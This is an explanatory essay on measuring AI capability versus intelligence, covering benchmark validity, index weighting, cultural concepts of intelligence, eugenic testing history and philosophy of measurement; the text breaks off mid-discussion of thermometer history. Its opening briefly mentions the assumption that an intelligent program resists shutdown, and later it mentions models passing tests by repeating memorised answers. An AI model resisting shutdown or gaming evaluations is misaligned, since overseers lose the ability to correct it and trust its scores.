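# Can AI capability be measured without relying on contested ideas of intelligence?

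## What does it mean to operationalise AI capability, and how could ordinary ideas of intelligence get in?

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as solving mathematics problems, repairing software or answering medical questions. Developers use the results to compare models (the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT), regulators use them to judge risks, and customers use them to decide what to buy. Some researchers prefer the word "capability" to "intelligence". In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) argues that intelligence has no agreed definition and that applying the term to AI may bring in assumptions from biology and lead to circular conclusions. For example, animals that people call intelligent also try to stay alive. Someone who expects the same of an intelligent computer program has assumed that it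 will resist shutdown before testing whether it does. Hoscilowicz instead uses capability, meaning what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, and considers it clearly measurable with benchmarks.

Whether replacing the word "intelligence" with "capability" achieves its purpose depends on how people build the measure and how they interpret it. The ordinary concept of intelligence, which people use when they call someone clever or stupid and often disagree about, could still influence either stage.

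### From a concept to a score

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts a model's capability with a person's height, which can be measured directly with a tape measure. Capability is a construct, an attribute that researchers have to infer from performance. It also differs from a tendency. A model may be able to write a working computer virus and still refuse nearly every request for one, so a capability claim has to state its conditions. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), these include the model's settings, the tools it can use and the limits on how much text it may produce.

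To operationalise a capability is to specify how to observe it, by fixing the tasks, conditions, scoring and scale. The result is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, define a task as a particular specification of a problem, as it appears in the dataset, and a metric as a way to summarise performance in a single number. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, illustrate this with the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. The capability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. Concluding from a score of 90% that a model reasons well about mathematics is an inference, and psychologists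 use the term construct validity for how well a score supports such an inference.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow from the social sciences a step that AI researchers often skip. Before testing for a loose concept, researchers should define it explicitly, choosing one of its many meanings and connecting it to things that someone can observe. They need that definition before they can ask whether the test fits it. Without one, benchmarks that start from different ideas can report results under the same name. Educators and philosophers disagree about what mathematical reasoning is, for example, and both MATH and FrontierMath report results about "mathematics", although MATH starts from problem-solving ability and FrontierMath from what AI might contribute to mathematical research.

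Benchmarks often lack an agreed definition of what they measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the articles defined what they meant to measure, and the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) to be contested. Where a definition is missing or loose, whoever writes the questions or grades the answers has to rely on their own understanding of the term. Wallach and colleagues describe this in two benchmarks of stereotyping, where crowdworkers had only a high-level definition of a stereotype. The same could happen with "reasoning", and most people's idea of reasoning is linked to their idea of intelligence.

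### Tasks and success

Anyone who builds a capability score has to decide which tasks to include, what counts as success, how to weight the results, what sets the scale and what to call the score. A better definition narrows these choices but doesn't remove them.

Ordinary ideas of intelligence could get in through the choice of tasks. A model could do endlessly many things, and a benchmark includes only a few hundred or a few thousand of them. Designers often reuse existing material. Bean and colleagues found human exams and other pre-existing sources in 38.2% of benchmarks. Most people think a person who passes the bar exam must be bright, and a designer may choose bar-exam questions for a model for the same reason. A law firm might choose the same questions because its staff need to know the rules of evidence, a reason that doesn't depend on any idea of brightness.

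Many tasks are chosen for neither of these reasons. Raji and colleagues examined two benchmarks meant to measure general abilities, ImageNet for recognising objects in pictures and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) for language. They expected the tasks to follow some system or some theory of the ability being tested, but the tasks looked to them like convenience samples. Choosing tasks for convenience doesn't itself bring in a folk theory of intelligence, but it leaves unexplained why the tasks should measure a "general" ability, and readers may supply an explanation from what they know of people. A person who can answer GLUE's questions can usually do much else with language, but a model's success on them doesn't establish that the model can too.

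Defining success can be difficult even when an answer is simply right or wrong. Carro and colleagues warn against confusing the criterion (what makes an output good) with the metric (the formula that stands in for it). For example, a model that has seen a problem in training can pass an exact-match test by repeating the stored answer. Bean and colleagues suggest that designers rule out such cases in the definition, on the ground that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. One could defend this exclusion by arguing that memorised answers are a poor guide to performance on new problems, which researchers can check by writing some. One could also argue that repeating an answer isn't real thinking, but this relies on the everyday distinction between a clever pupil and one who crams.

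Open-ended work makes the difficulty worse. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects in which AI judges compare two submissions and pick the one with the deeper and better-structured analysis (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Unless the instructions fully define depth, the judges' verdicts will reflect whatever sense of "deep" they absorbed from human writing. The firm's business-software test, AutomationBench-AA, avoids this problem because programs check the final state of the simulated apps. A model that breaks a safety rule gets zero for the task.

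### Weights

Suppose that model A scores 90 in coding, 80 in mathematics and 40 in social tasks, while model B scores 70, 70 and 75. Which is more capable overall?

| Rule for combining the results | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three count equally | 70 | 71.7 | B |
| Coding counts twice | 75 | 71.25 | A |
| Social tasks left out | 85 | 70 | A |
| Number of categories won | 2 | 1 | A |

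With equal weights, A's average is (90 + 80 + 40) ÷ 3 and B's is (70 + 70 + 75) ÷ 3, so B leads. Doubling the weight on coding changes A's average to (180 + 80 + 40) ÷ 4 and puts A ahead. A leads whenever coding counts for more than 1.25 times as much as each of the other two categories. The scores don't determine which weights to use, and equal weights aren't a neutral default, because their effect depends on how someone drew the categories. If coding is split into "writing code" and "repairing code", and each model keeps its old coding score in both, equal weights over the four categories give the same averages as doubling the weight on coding, shown in the second row of the table.

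The ordinary concept of intelligence can clearly influence the comparison here. Someone who sees programming and mathematics as signs of intelligence, and tact as a pleasant extra, will find A's lead natural, while someone who thinks that understanding a social situation takes intelligence will find B's lead natural.

Anyone who builds a real index must make the same decision. The current Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, version 5.0.1, combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each weighted at 25%. It has no category for social tasks. Version 4.1, announced in June, had ten components with weights from 4% to 20%. Artificial Analysis (2026) presented it as a shift towards agentic work, in which a model carries out many steps with tools. The firm may have had good reasons for both schemes, but those reasons rested on judgements about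 what matters, which it could not have derived from test results.

Formal methods can make the choice less arbitrary. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats benchmarking as a voting problem, in which each metric ranks the models as a voter ranks candidates. The last row of the table is a small majority vote of this kind. With three or more models, majority votes can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, though the paper identifies many realistic cases where this does not happen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) replaces hand-chosen weights with a statistical model that places the capability of AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. But somebody still has to pick the benchmarks, and a set of forty coding tests and two social skill tests will give a scale that mostly measures coding.

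### Scale and name

A score also needs units. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no current measure of AI capability has units of constant size, like degrees Celsius. If one pupil gets six questions out of ten and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it doesn't follow that they are 50% better. Similarly, averaging the scores in the table above assumes that ten points of coding and ten points of social skill are comparable amounts, which they may not be.

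Human performance is often used as a reference point. Bean and colleagues found a comparison with a human baseline in 32.4% of the articles they reviewed. In version 4.1 of its index, Artificial Analysis set human performance at 1000 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. The test is scored by Elo, a rating that the firm computes from pairwise comparisons. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, scored 1818. Measuring how some people did on these tasks requires no theory of intelligence, but a reader who takes 1818 to mean "much smarter than a person" is adding one. The reference point can also be a model. Artificial Analysis now anchors a later version of the same test to a DeepSeek model, at 1600.

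The name of an index doesn't change its scores, but it does change what people conclude from them. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* covers six indices for professional fields such as law, medicine and finance, which the firm publishes alongside its Intelligence Index. They reuse many of the same tests. One of these, a set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond, appears under the heading "reasoning" in five of the six, and the firm describes reasoning as statutory interpretation for lawyers and as valuation for accountants. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) object to treating a limited technical performance as public evidence of "reasoning", with journalists, buyers and officials seeing the label without the test.

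Some evidence suggests that such labels imply finer distinctions than the tests can make. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They sorted the 17 capability benchmarks under four concepts, including reasoning and knowledge. If these labels mark different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. The accuracy score on BBQ, a safety benchmark that tests for social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other tests of bias. These results do not show that reasoning and knowledge are one ability, because the labels were broad, and tests of distinct abilities will still rank models alike if some models are better at everything. But they are a good reason not to infer what a benchmark measures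 from its title.

### What it takes to inherit a meaning

A measure relies on an ordinary idea of intelligence when some step in building it or interpreting its results can be justified only by appeal to that idea. A designer may have picked a task because it seemed to require intelligence, but the measure does not depend on that impression if there is another adequate reason to use the task, such as that accountants do it every week.

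A measure can share a word or a history with an ordinary idea without relying on that idea. Physicists call one property of quarks "charm", but they measure it without using the ordinary idea of charm. Engineers based horsepower on the work of horses, but now convert it to watts without reference to horses. AI benchmarks also inherit many features from their history. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its question-writers choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A benchmark that reuses AIME questions inherits this quirk, and may mislead about how models cope with larger numbers. But the quirk exists for the convenience of human contestants, and we can explain or remove it without appealing to an idea of intelligence.

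Whether a step in operationalising capability inherits anything from ordinary ideas of intelligence depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Artificial Analysis publishes two kinds of index that share many tests. It weights its professional indices by how often each capability comes up in the work of the field, drawing on a taxonomy of work activities. Critics can dispute those frequencies, and a survey of lawyers, for example, could correct them. The firm describes its Intelligence Index as a synthesis of "overall language model intelligence". That index gives four areas equal weight, and no survey of any profession could settle whether science should count for exactly as much as coding. The firm could defend the equal weights as a convention that is useful for following models over time, in which case the score inherits nothing from the ordinary concept of intelligence as long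 as readers treat it as a convention. If the firm instead argues that a system good at these four things is what we mean by an intelligent one, the measure depends on the ordinary concept.

### The possible answers

One answer is that capability can be measured free of such meanings. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose to drop intelligence and measure generality, which they define as a model's expected performance over an environment of tasks:

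E(M) = 𝔼ₜ∼Q [f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is the performance of model M on task t, between 0 and 1, and Q is a probability distribution that fixes how much each task counts. Using the formula doesn't require assuming a hidden quality called intelligence or a permanent list of tasks. It does require choosing Q, which is the same weighting problem as before. In the example above, equal weights give each category a Q of one third, while counting coding twice gives coding one half and the other two categories one quarter each. Dhar and colleagues reply that evaluators need only specify a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of testing. The dispute is then about what the sample should represent, and whether anyone can specify that for a general-purpose system without thinking of general intelligence.

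Others hold that measures of capability cannot be separated from ideas of intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Making Intelligence*, come closest to this view. They call intelligence a thick concept, one that both describes and praises, as "open-minded" does. They argue that ethical values enter AI benchmarks through the choice of tasks and the standards of validity, so a value-neutral benchmark is neither possible nor desirable. Their argument applies directly to how tasks are weighted, but it rules out the separation only if those value judgements depend on a view of intelligence. Some do not, since a hospital can weight tasks by how much errors harm patients without any view of intelligence.

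A more limited position is that measurement can avoid the ordinary concept of intelligence only for narrow tasks. Raji and colleagues point out that shared benchmarks developed around narrowly defined tasks such as speech recognition and machine translation, where researchers could check the test against the practical task. They deny that any dataset can test general ability in the same way.

Finally, one might deliberately keep the ordinary meaning. People ask how capable AI is partly because they care about intelligence as they already understand it, and a measure unconnected to that understanding might not capture what they want to know. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term explication for replacing a vague concept with an exact one that is close enough to serve the same purpose, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) applies his standards to intelligence. This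 answer is partly a recommendation, so a person could accept it for general indices and still agree with Raji and colleagues about speech recognition.

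## What do people ordinarily mean by intelligence, and what do they disagree about?

Anyone who wants to exclude the ordinary concept of intelligence from a measure, or deliberately include it, needs to know what the concept is. Psychologists have asked people about it since at least the 1970s, but philosophers have paid it much less attention. In *Street Smarts* (2021), the philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry uses the psychologists' findings to argue that calling someone intelligent means saying they are comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that the speaker thinks worth solving. Curry calls these problems "puzzles", and they can be anything from an equation to the choice of a remedy for a sick child.

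### Better than others, at something worth doing

On this account, intelligence is an evaluative concept. Being good at something implies a standard of success, and calling a problem "worth solving" adds a judgement about which successes matter. Two people who watch a teenager talk a shopkeeper into a discount may agree about everything that happened but disagree about whether it took intelligence, because only one of them regards haggling as a real intellectual problem.

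The concept is also comparative. Intelligent people solve puzzles better than most of their peers. Reading a newspaper might therefore show that a three-year-old is intelligent, but it doesn't show that an adult is in a country where nearly everyone can read. Curry contrasts this with skill, since we can call someone a skilled carpenter without comparing them to other carpenters. A capability is like a skill in this respect, because whether an AI model can repair a program under stated conditions doesn't depend on how many other models can.

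Curry also argues that people who call someone clever are describing a disposition to think and act well, as the philosopher Gilbert Ryle held in the 1940s, rather than guessing at what goes on in that person's brain.

### What people say when researchers ask them

*People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980) found that people have a well-formed picture of an intelligent person, and that experts' picture is much like laypeople's. In the first of three experiments, people in a college library, at a supermarket and at a railway station listed behaviours typical of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. In the second, experts and laypeople rated those behaviours. In the third, laypeople judged the intelligence of fictitious people from written descriptions. According to *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory* (Coane, Cipollini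 and colleagues, 2023), the behaviours fell into three groups: problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence.

The laypeople in the second experiment also took an IQ test. Those who described themselves as closer to the ideal tended to score higher, and the relationship was quite strong. This suggests that the ordinary concept and the tests overlap, at least among the Americans who took part. However, people who had done well at school may also have been readier to describe themselves flatteringly. The overlap is also incomplete, because the ordinary concept includes social competence and conventional intelligence tests don't measure it.

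Experts' definitions of intelligence have changed little over time. In *Human abilities*, Sternberg and Kaufman compare symposia held in 1921 and 1986. Experts at both stressed the ability to learn and to adapt to one's environment. Those in 1986 added the ability to understand and control one's own thinking, which Aristotle had already considered important. Specialists who design intelligence tests therefore probably start from roughly the same idea of intelligence as laypeople.

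Coane and colleagues asked 402 young adults in the United States, all with at least a high school education, a more open question, "what does being intelligent mean to you?" Many described intelligence as many-sided or connected it with solving problems, but overall the respondents emphasized knowledge. This is awkward for Curry, because knowing a great deal isn't the same as being good at solving problems. Curry can reply that people's models of intelligence vary in how much they include. A "thin" model might include only abstract reasoning, while a "thick" one might also require true beliefs, sensible desires or persistence. But the more a model includes, the less the idea of problem-solving explains what people mean.

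### Which problems count

What people mean by intelligence tends to depend on what they count as success. Curry cites a 1993 study by Okagaki and Sternberg of parents of schoolchildren in the United States. White and Asian parents who stressed achievement at school tended to see analytical ability as central to intelligence, while Latino parents who stressed success in dealing with other people tended to see social competence as central. Curry also cites Serpell's research from the 1970s with the Chewa people of Zambia, who see obedience and cooperation as central to intelligence because these traits help the community as well as the individual.

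One might object that these researchers have mistranslated, and that a Chewa word covering obedience perhaps means something like "good character", in which case the Chewa don't disagree with anyone about intelligence. *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence* (Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues, 2001) gives a way to examine this objection. It found that Luo speakers in rural Kenya express the concept mainly through four words: *rieko*, *luoro*, *paro* and *winjo*. Curry describes the four kinds of intelligence as based on knowledge, respect, practice and initiative. Other children, teachers and adults in the community rated children on these qualities, and the researchers compared the ratings with scores on Western ability tests and school results in English and mathematics.

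The four Luo concepts formed two clusters, cognitive competence and social-emotional competence. Only *rieko* and the cognitive cluster correlated with the test and school results. Sternberg's American respondents also listed social competence when asked, in English, about intelligence. A sceptic who concludes that *rieko* is the Luo word for intelligence, and that the other words name different virtues, would also have to say that many Americans misunderstand the English word.

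A related study, *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence* (Sternberg, 2001), tested 85 children aged 12 to 15 in a village in western Kenya. The main test covered their informal knowledge of herbal medicines, which the villagers consider important for coping with their environment. Curry adds that more than 95% of the children there had parasitic illnesses, and that they used the remedies on themselves and others. The children also took tests of fluid intelligence (reasoning about abstract problems) and crystallised intelligence (reasoning that draws on acquired knowledge). Knowledge of remedies was uncorrelated with the fluid scores and negatively correlated with a crystallised measure that tested English vocabulary.

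Many families in the village placed little value on Western schooling, and some adults would not take a studious child as an apprentice. The negative correlation may therefore reflect how children spent their time, since those learning English vocabulary had less time to learn about herbs. It doesn't establish that the two abilities conflict, and 85 children from one village are a small basis for general claims about how abilities are related. Still, the study makes it hard to treat the vocabulary score as a stand-in for the competence the villagers valued.

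The materials used in a test can affect who does better, even when the task stays the same. Gatley (2025), in *Education without intelligence*, mentions a 1979 experiment in which Serpell gave English and Zambian children one test in several versions. The English children did better with pen and paper, the Zambian children did better with wire, and the two groups did equally well with clay. Someone who had seen only the pen-and-paper results might have concluded that the English children were more intelligent.

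Curry draws the relativist conclusion from such findings that a person's ability is real whoever is judging, but counts as intelligence only relative to someone's model of an intelligent person. For example, if a child has dropped out of school but knows which plant treats which illness, her uncle in Usenge might judge her intelligent and an American teacher might judge her unintelligent, and both would be right relative to their own models.

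Many psychologists would disagree, saying that intelligence is a single objective quantity that IQ tests measure well. Curry answers that the villagers would then be systematically misusing the word, even though they use it successfully to predict who will do well in their community. This is a good argument about what people mean by intelligence, but it leaves open whether a scientist could define a different and more useful concept under the same name.

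### One ability or several

English speakers distinguish book smarts from street smarts, and *Academic and practical intelligence* notes that everyday conceptions of intelligence in the United States and elsewhere partly separate the two. But people may not distinguish kinds of intelligence very sharply. Coane and colleagues describe earlier research in which laypeople clearly distinguished intelligent from unintelligent behaviour but made no strong distinctions among kinds of intelligent behaviour.

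Psychologists are divided too. Those who emphasise the general factor point out that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Howard Gardner proposed several separate intelligences, including musical and bodily ones, and Sternberg holds that which abilities count as intelligences depends on the culture. Against Gardner's scheme, Gatley cites a 2006 study in which Visser, Ashton and Vernon found that most of Gardner's intelligences correlated closely with general intelligence. They suggested that the musical and bodily ones were better called talents.

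Correlations can't establish what the ordinary word "intelligence" refers to, since distinct properties, such as height and weight, can be correlated. How people use the word is better evidence. The philosopher Michael Hand, whom Gatley discusses, observes that someone who calls their daughter intelligent normally has no particular activity in mind. A listener who asked "intelligent at what?" would have misunderstood. This may be part of why some people still want to know how intelligent an AI model is after seeing a long list of its capabilities.

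### Inborn or acquired

*Exploring the Prototypical Definitions of Intelligent Engineers* distinguishes whether intelligence is fixed from what it consists of. Two teachers may both think of intelligence as quick abstract reasoning, while only one believes school can improve it.

The encyclopaedia article *Intelligence* says the evidence consistently shows that differences in intelligence have a biological basis. The philosopher Catherine Malabou, whom Gatley also discusses, argues from research on how brains and gene activity change over a lifetime that intelligence is neither innate nor fixed. These positions are partly compatible, because a trait can have a biological basis and still respond to practice. Curry (2025), in *On IQ and Other Sciencey Descriptions of Minds*, observes that athletic abilities are about as heritable as IQ, yet nobody concludes from this that training is useless.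 Average IQ scores also rose too quickly during the twentieth century for genetic change to explain the increase.

Curry's definition of intelligence doesn't depend on where an ability came from. On Hand's account, some of a person's history does matter, because intelligence is an aptitude for activities that involve theory, such as planning, arguing and explaining. Someone with this aptitude learns these activities easily, so a person who masters them only after years of hard work is competent but not necessarily intelligent in Hand's sense. People who share this view might accept that a language model can do many things but deny that it is intelligent, since it needed an enormous amount of text to learn them.

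### Worth and authority

Intelligence affects how people value one another and animals. According to Curry, people in many cultures take intelligence as a sign of moral virtue and see those who break social norms as less intelligent. Gatley suggests that a belief that chimpanzees are more intelligent than cows helps explain why people who eat beef would refuse to eat a chimpanzee.

Some of the people who shaped the modern idea of intelligence went much further. In Britain, Francis Galton wanted the most gifted people to have more children and the less gifted to have fewer, until the less gifted disappeared. He also placed the British and other northern Europeans at the peak of human development. In the United States, Gatley writes, Henry Goddard used intelligence tests to declare 3% of the population "feebleminded", and argued for segregating "feebleminded" children from society and sterilising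 them. Thirty-three states passed laws permitting sterilisation, and institutions sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of whom did not know what was happening to them.

Goddard had translated a French test that Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed to find schoolchildren who needed extra help. Curry describes Goddard's purposes in bringing it to America as expressly eugenic, racist and xenophobic. Goddard later told an audience at Princeton that human conduct depends chiefly on a single mental process called intelligence, which he argued is almost entirely inherited. By then the US Army had also used test results to choose officers from among its recruits. A team led by Robert Yerkes, the president of the American Psychological Association, had adapted one of the tests for the Army in 1917.

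Scholars ranked whole societies in a similar spirit. *The Illusion of Culture-free Intelligence Testing* describes how the anthropologist Edward Tylor judged a culture's stage of development by criteria that mainly included its industrial arts, such as metal toolmaking, and the extent of its scientific knowledge. These criteria reflected problems that Victorian Britain thought worth solving and was comparatively good at solving, so the ranking was likely to favour Britain.

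Even if intelligence were a single, inherited and measurable quantity, Goddard's conclusion that people with little of it should not have children would still need a moral premise. This premise is easy to overlook because, in ordinary use, "intelligent" is a word of praise and "stupid" is an insult. Saying that a person or a machine can solve a certain class of equations is not in itself praise, although a listener may hear it that way.

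### How IQ entered everyday speech

The ordinary concept of intelligence changed while psychologists were measuring it. Donald Trump has called Joe Biden a "low IQ individual", an insult that would have meant nothing in 1900. Curry traces how IQ entered ordinary speech. American schools and the army adopted tests descended from Binet and Simon's, and in 1926 the College Board adapted the army's exam into the SAT for university admissions. By 1946, when Mensa was founded for people with scores in the top 2%, much of the public equated IQ with intelligence.

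Curry argues that the tests then changed people as well as the language. Since schools and employers rewarded high scores, parents and children worked on the skills that the tests measured. More people came to fit the tests' model of an intelligent person, and the model came to seem more natural. Curry compares scientific psychology to a research and development department for everyday talk about minds, because it produces new concepts that the public may or may not adopt. Cognitive dissonance and the type A personality are other examples.

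Curry accepts that IQ tests detect a real cluster of analytical abilities, but considers IQ a poor way to describe people for most everyday purposes. In 1926 the psychologist Catherine Cox estimated the IQs of famous men from their biographies. She put Leibniz and John Stuart Mill at 185 or higher, and Cervantes and the physicist Michael Faraday at around 105. Even if these estimates were sound, we would learn very little from them about what enabled Cervantes to write *Don Quixote* or Faraday to do his experiments.

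It is hard to say how much the tests caused the change in meaning. Industrial and office work might have made people value abstract reasoning anyway. The replacement is also incomplete, since the young Americans whom Coane and colleagues surveyed in 2020 emphasised knowledge and described intelligence as many-sided. But if Curry is even partly right, there is no longer a purely popular concept of intelligence to compare a scientific measure with. An AI benchmark may match people's sense of what takes intelligence partly because a century of tests helped form that sense.

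### Doing without the word

Gatley proposes that teachers avoid the word "intelligent", as they already avoid "stupid". Schools use the concept of intelligence to select pupils for competitive places and to decide who needs support. Gatley argues that it works poorly for both purposes and causes harm, because low scores damage children's self-esteem and selection by test favours children from richer families while appearing objective.

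Gatley also considers whether a better concept of intelligence would help. Hand's concept would leave the judgement to teachers, who have their own prejudices. Under Gardner's, the same children would probably get high marks in most categories. Malabou treats intelligence as belonging to communities, which avoids ranking children but doesn't help a teacher decide which child needs help with reading.

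Gatley recommends competence as an alternative, meaning how good someone is at a particular thing at a particular time. If a pupil who hopes to study medicine gets a low score on an intelligence test, a teacher can only say that the pupil is probably the wrong sort of candidate. If the same pupil does badly in a science exam, the two can discuss what went wrong and how to improve. Hoscilowicz similarly proposes speaking of an AI system's capability instead of its intelligence, but Gatley is mainly concerned with harm to people and makes no claim about the use of the word "intelligence" outside education.

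A school can most easily select for competence instead of intelligence when it knows which competence it needs. A medical school, for example, can require chemistry. A school choosing eleven-year-olds for a general academic education has no such obvious subject to test, so it may rely on an idea of what makes a child bright.

One defence of the concept is that its meaning is more stable than the disputes suggest. In Curry's view, people in every culture researchers have studied think of intelligence as the capacity to solve puzzles comparatively well. In many of these cultures, and perhaps all, that includes getting right answers to familiar problems and learning quickly how to solve new ones. This reasonably answers someone who thinks the word has no common meaning, although the agreement is partly a matter of definition, since Curry would not count a concept unrelated to solving puzzles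 as a concept of intelligence. Curry's view doesn't answer Gatley, because a concept with a clear, widely shared meaning can still do harm in a classroom.

The common core is also too general to base a test on. Curry concedes that people identify intelligence with the particular abilities they use to fill in this sparse definition, rather than with the definition itself. One designer could fill a benchmark with mathematical proofs and another with medical remedies and negotiations, and both could truthfully say they were testing the ability to solve problems.

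## Can a technical term ever leave its ordinary meaning behind?

If the ordinary concept of intelligence is too general to base a test on, a designer could define a precise new concept and measure that instead. Physicists have done this with everyday concepts for centuries, but philosophers disagree about what happens to the old meanings.

### A concept as a set of operations

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to devise new ones and ask what "pressure" meant where no instrument had worked. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he answered that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations by which we measure it. This view is usually called operationalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Einstein also inspired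 it. Einstein had seen that "at the same time" has no fixed meaning for distant events until someone specifies how to check it.

Bridgman applied the idea to length. We measure a football pitch with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light, and Bridgman held that these are two concepts with one name. If both methods gave the same numbers wherever both could be used, he thought scientists had a practical reason to keep the shared name, but not proof that the methods measured the same thing.

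This view appeals to anyone who wants to avoid arguing about meanings. If "mathematical ability" just means a score on the benchmark GSM8K under stated settings, nobody has to ask what mathematical ability really is. The view also appealed to psychologists. Edward Tolman treated hunger in rats as the time since they last ate. Edwin Boring, who welcomed Bridgman's ideas, had already said that intelligence is what the tests test.

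If a method defines a concept, the method can't be wrong. Suppose we mark a mercury thermometer, an alcohol one and a water one at 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. Most people would say that at least two of them are wrong, but a strict operationist has to say that each measures its own quantity correctly. On that view, no one could build a better thermometer, because a new instrument would measure a new quantity. Similarly, a model that had memorised the answers to GSM8K would have as much "GSM8K ability" as one that worked them out, and correcting a mistake in the answer key would define a new ability instead of improving the test.

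The philosopher Carl Hempel added that operationism would break science up into endless concepts of length and temperature, when science aims to explain a lot with a few connected concepts. Bridgman later admitted that the 1927 statement went too far when taken out of context. By the 1950s, psychologists who still used operational definitions treated them as provisional. On this approach, a researcher counts time since feeding as evidence of hunger for now, but accepts that hunger may turn out to be something more. We can then ask again whether a test is valid, but only because the concept has some meaning beyond the test. For a measure of AI capability, that further meaning might come from a scientific theory or from the ordinary concept that the designer hoped to avoid.

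### Replacing a concept

Rudolf Carnap's method of explication, set out most fully in 1950, keeps a looser connection between the old concept and the new one. Carnap required the new concept to be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most of its uses. It should also be exact, fruitful, and as simple as the other requirements allow. A scientific concept is fruitful if it helps to state many general laws.

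*On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) goes through Carnap's example of replacing the everyday concept "warmer" with temperature. The two concepts are similar because when one thing feels warmer than another, it usually has a higher temperature. Rules about thermometers make temperature exact. Temperature is fruitful because it appears in laws such as the ideal gas law, an equation that relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. "Warmer" couldn't appear in such an equation. Both the rules and the laws are simple.

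A technical term can depart from its ordinary meaning when similarity to that meaning conflicts with the other requirements. People once counted whales as fish, and biologists stopped because a concept of fish that excluded whales was more useful in their research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* adds that no explication is simply correct, only more or less suitable for a purpose, and that several replacements for one concept can exist side by side.

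Carnap's requirements are rather vague. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* points out, Carnap left open in what respects the new concept must be similar to the old one. Carnap also didn't explain how to count laws, although trivial rewordings can turn one law into any number of them. The vagueness about similarity matters more for AI capability, because people who disagree about whether social skill is part of intelligence will want the new concept to preserve different uses of the old one.

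### Changing the subject

In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that replacing an ordinary term with an exact one often changes the subject. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart.

Pinder develops the objection with a puzzle about warmth. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. It can't be both, and there seems to be no reason to say only one of them is wrong, so perhaps the plate isn't really warm or cold at all. Talking about temperature instead avoids the puzzle, because a thermometer can show that at least one of them has misjudged the plate's temperature. But replacing the ordinary concept of warmth doesn't explain why neither of them seemed wrong about whether the plate was warm.

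Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but too crude for some of them. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, a specialized cutting instrument, and nobody complains that this avoids the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Carnap also thought that many philosophical puzzles come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so we lose nothing when they disappear. The philosopher Patrick Maher answered that the comparison fails because Strawson's philosopher wants to understand the ordinary concept, whereas the bacteriologist never had a problem about pocketknives.

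It therefore matters what someone wants to know. Pinder notes that when astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006 and excluded Pluto, they wanted a principled way to classify objects in space. They weren't trying to understand the everyday idea of a planet, so they could safely replace it. A company that wants to know whether a model can repair its software is in the same position. But if someone asks whether the model is as intelligent as a person, and we tell them how many programs it repaired, we have answered a different question.

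A designer could try to avoid Strawson's objection by keeping the new concept very close to the old one. Strawson replied that the designer would then have to describe the old concept accurately to show how the two were related, and that this description would provide most of the explanation. Builders who claim that their index tracks what people mean by intelligence would therefore need to explain what people mean, which they may have hoped to avoid.

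### How temperature became measurable

Temperature is the best-known case of a measured concept that became independent of an everyday one. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells its history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). People could feel that some things were hotter than others long before they had instruments. The first instruments were thermoscopes, in which a fluid expands when heated. A thermoscope shows which of two things is hotter, but not by how much. People had reason to trust them because the fluid generally rose when things felt hotter.

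Thermoscopes could then correct the sense of touch. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope shows that the water has the same temperature throughout. It is reasonable to trust the thermoscope because touch gives conflicting results for the same water, while the thermoscope is consistent and agrees with touch in most other cases. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course slides on the book, quotes Chang's principle that a new standard should respect the old one without always obeying it. In what Chang calls epistemic iteration, scientists use an imperfect standard to build a better one, which can reveal faults in the first. Chang compares this to seeing the scratches on your glasses while wearing them.

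A thermometer maker needs fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, to put numbers on the scale. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman used his own standard. Over the following decades, people proposed fixed points that included the temperature of the Paris Observatory's cellars and that of the hottest water a person could bear to hold a hand in.

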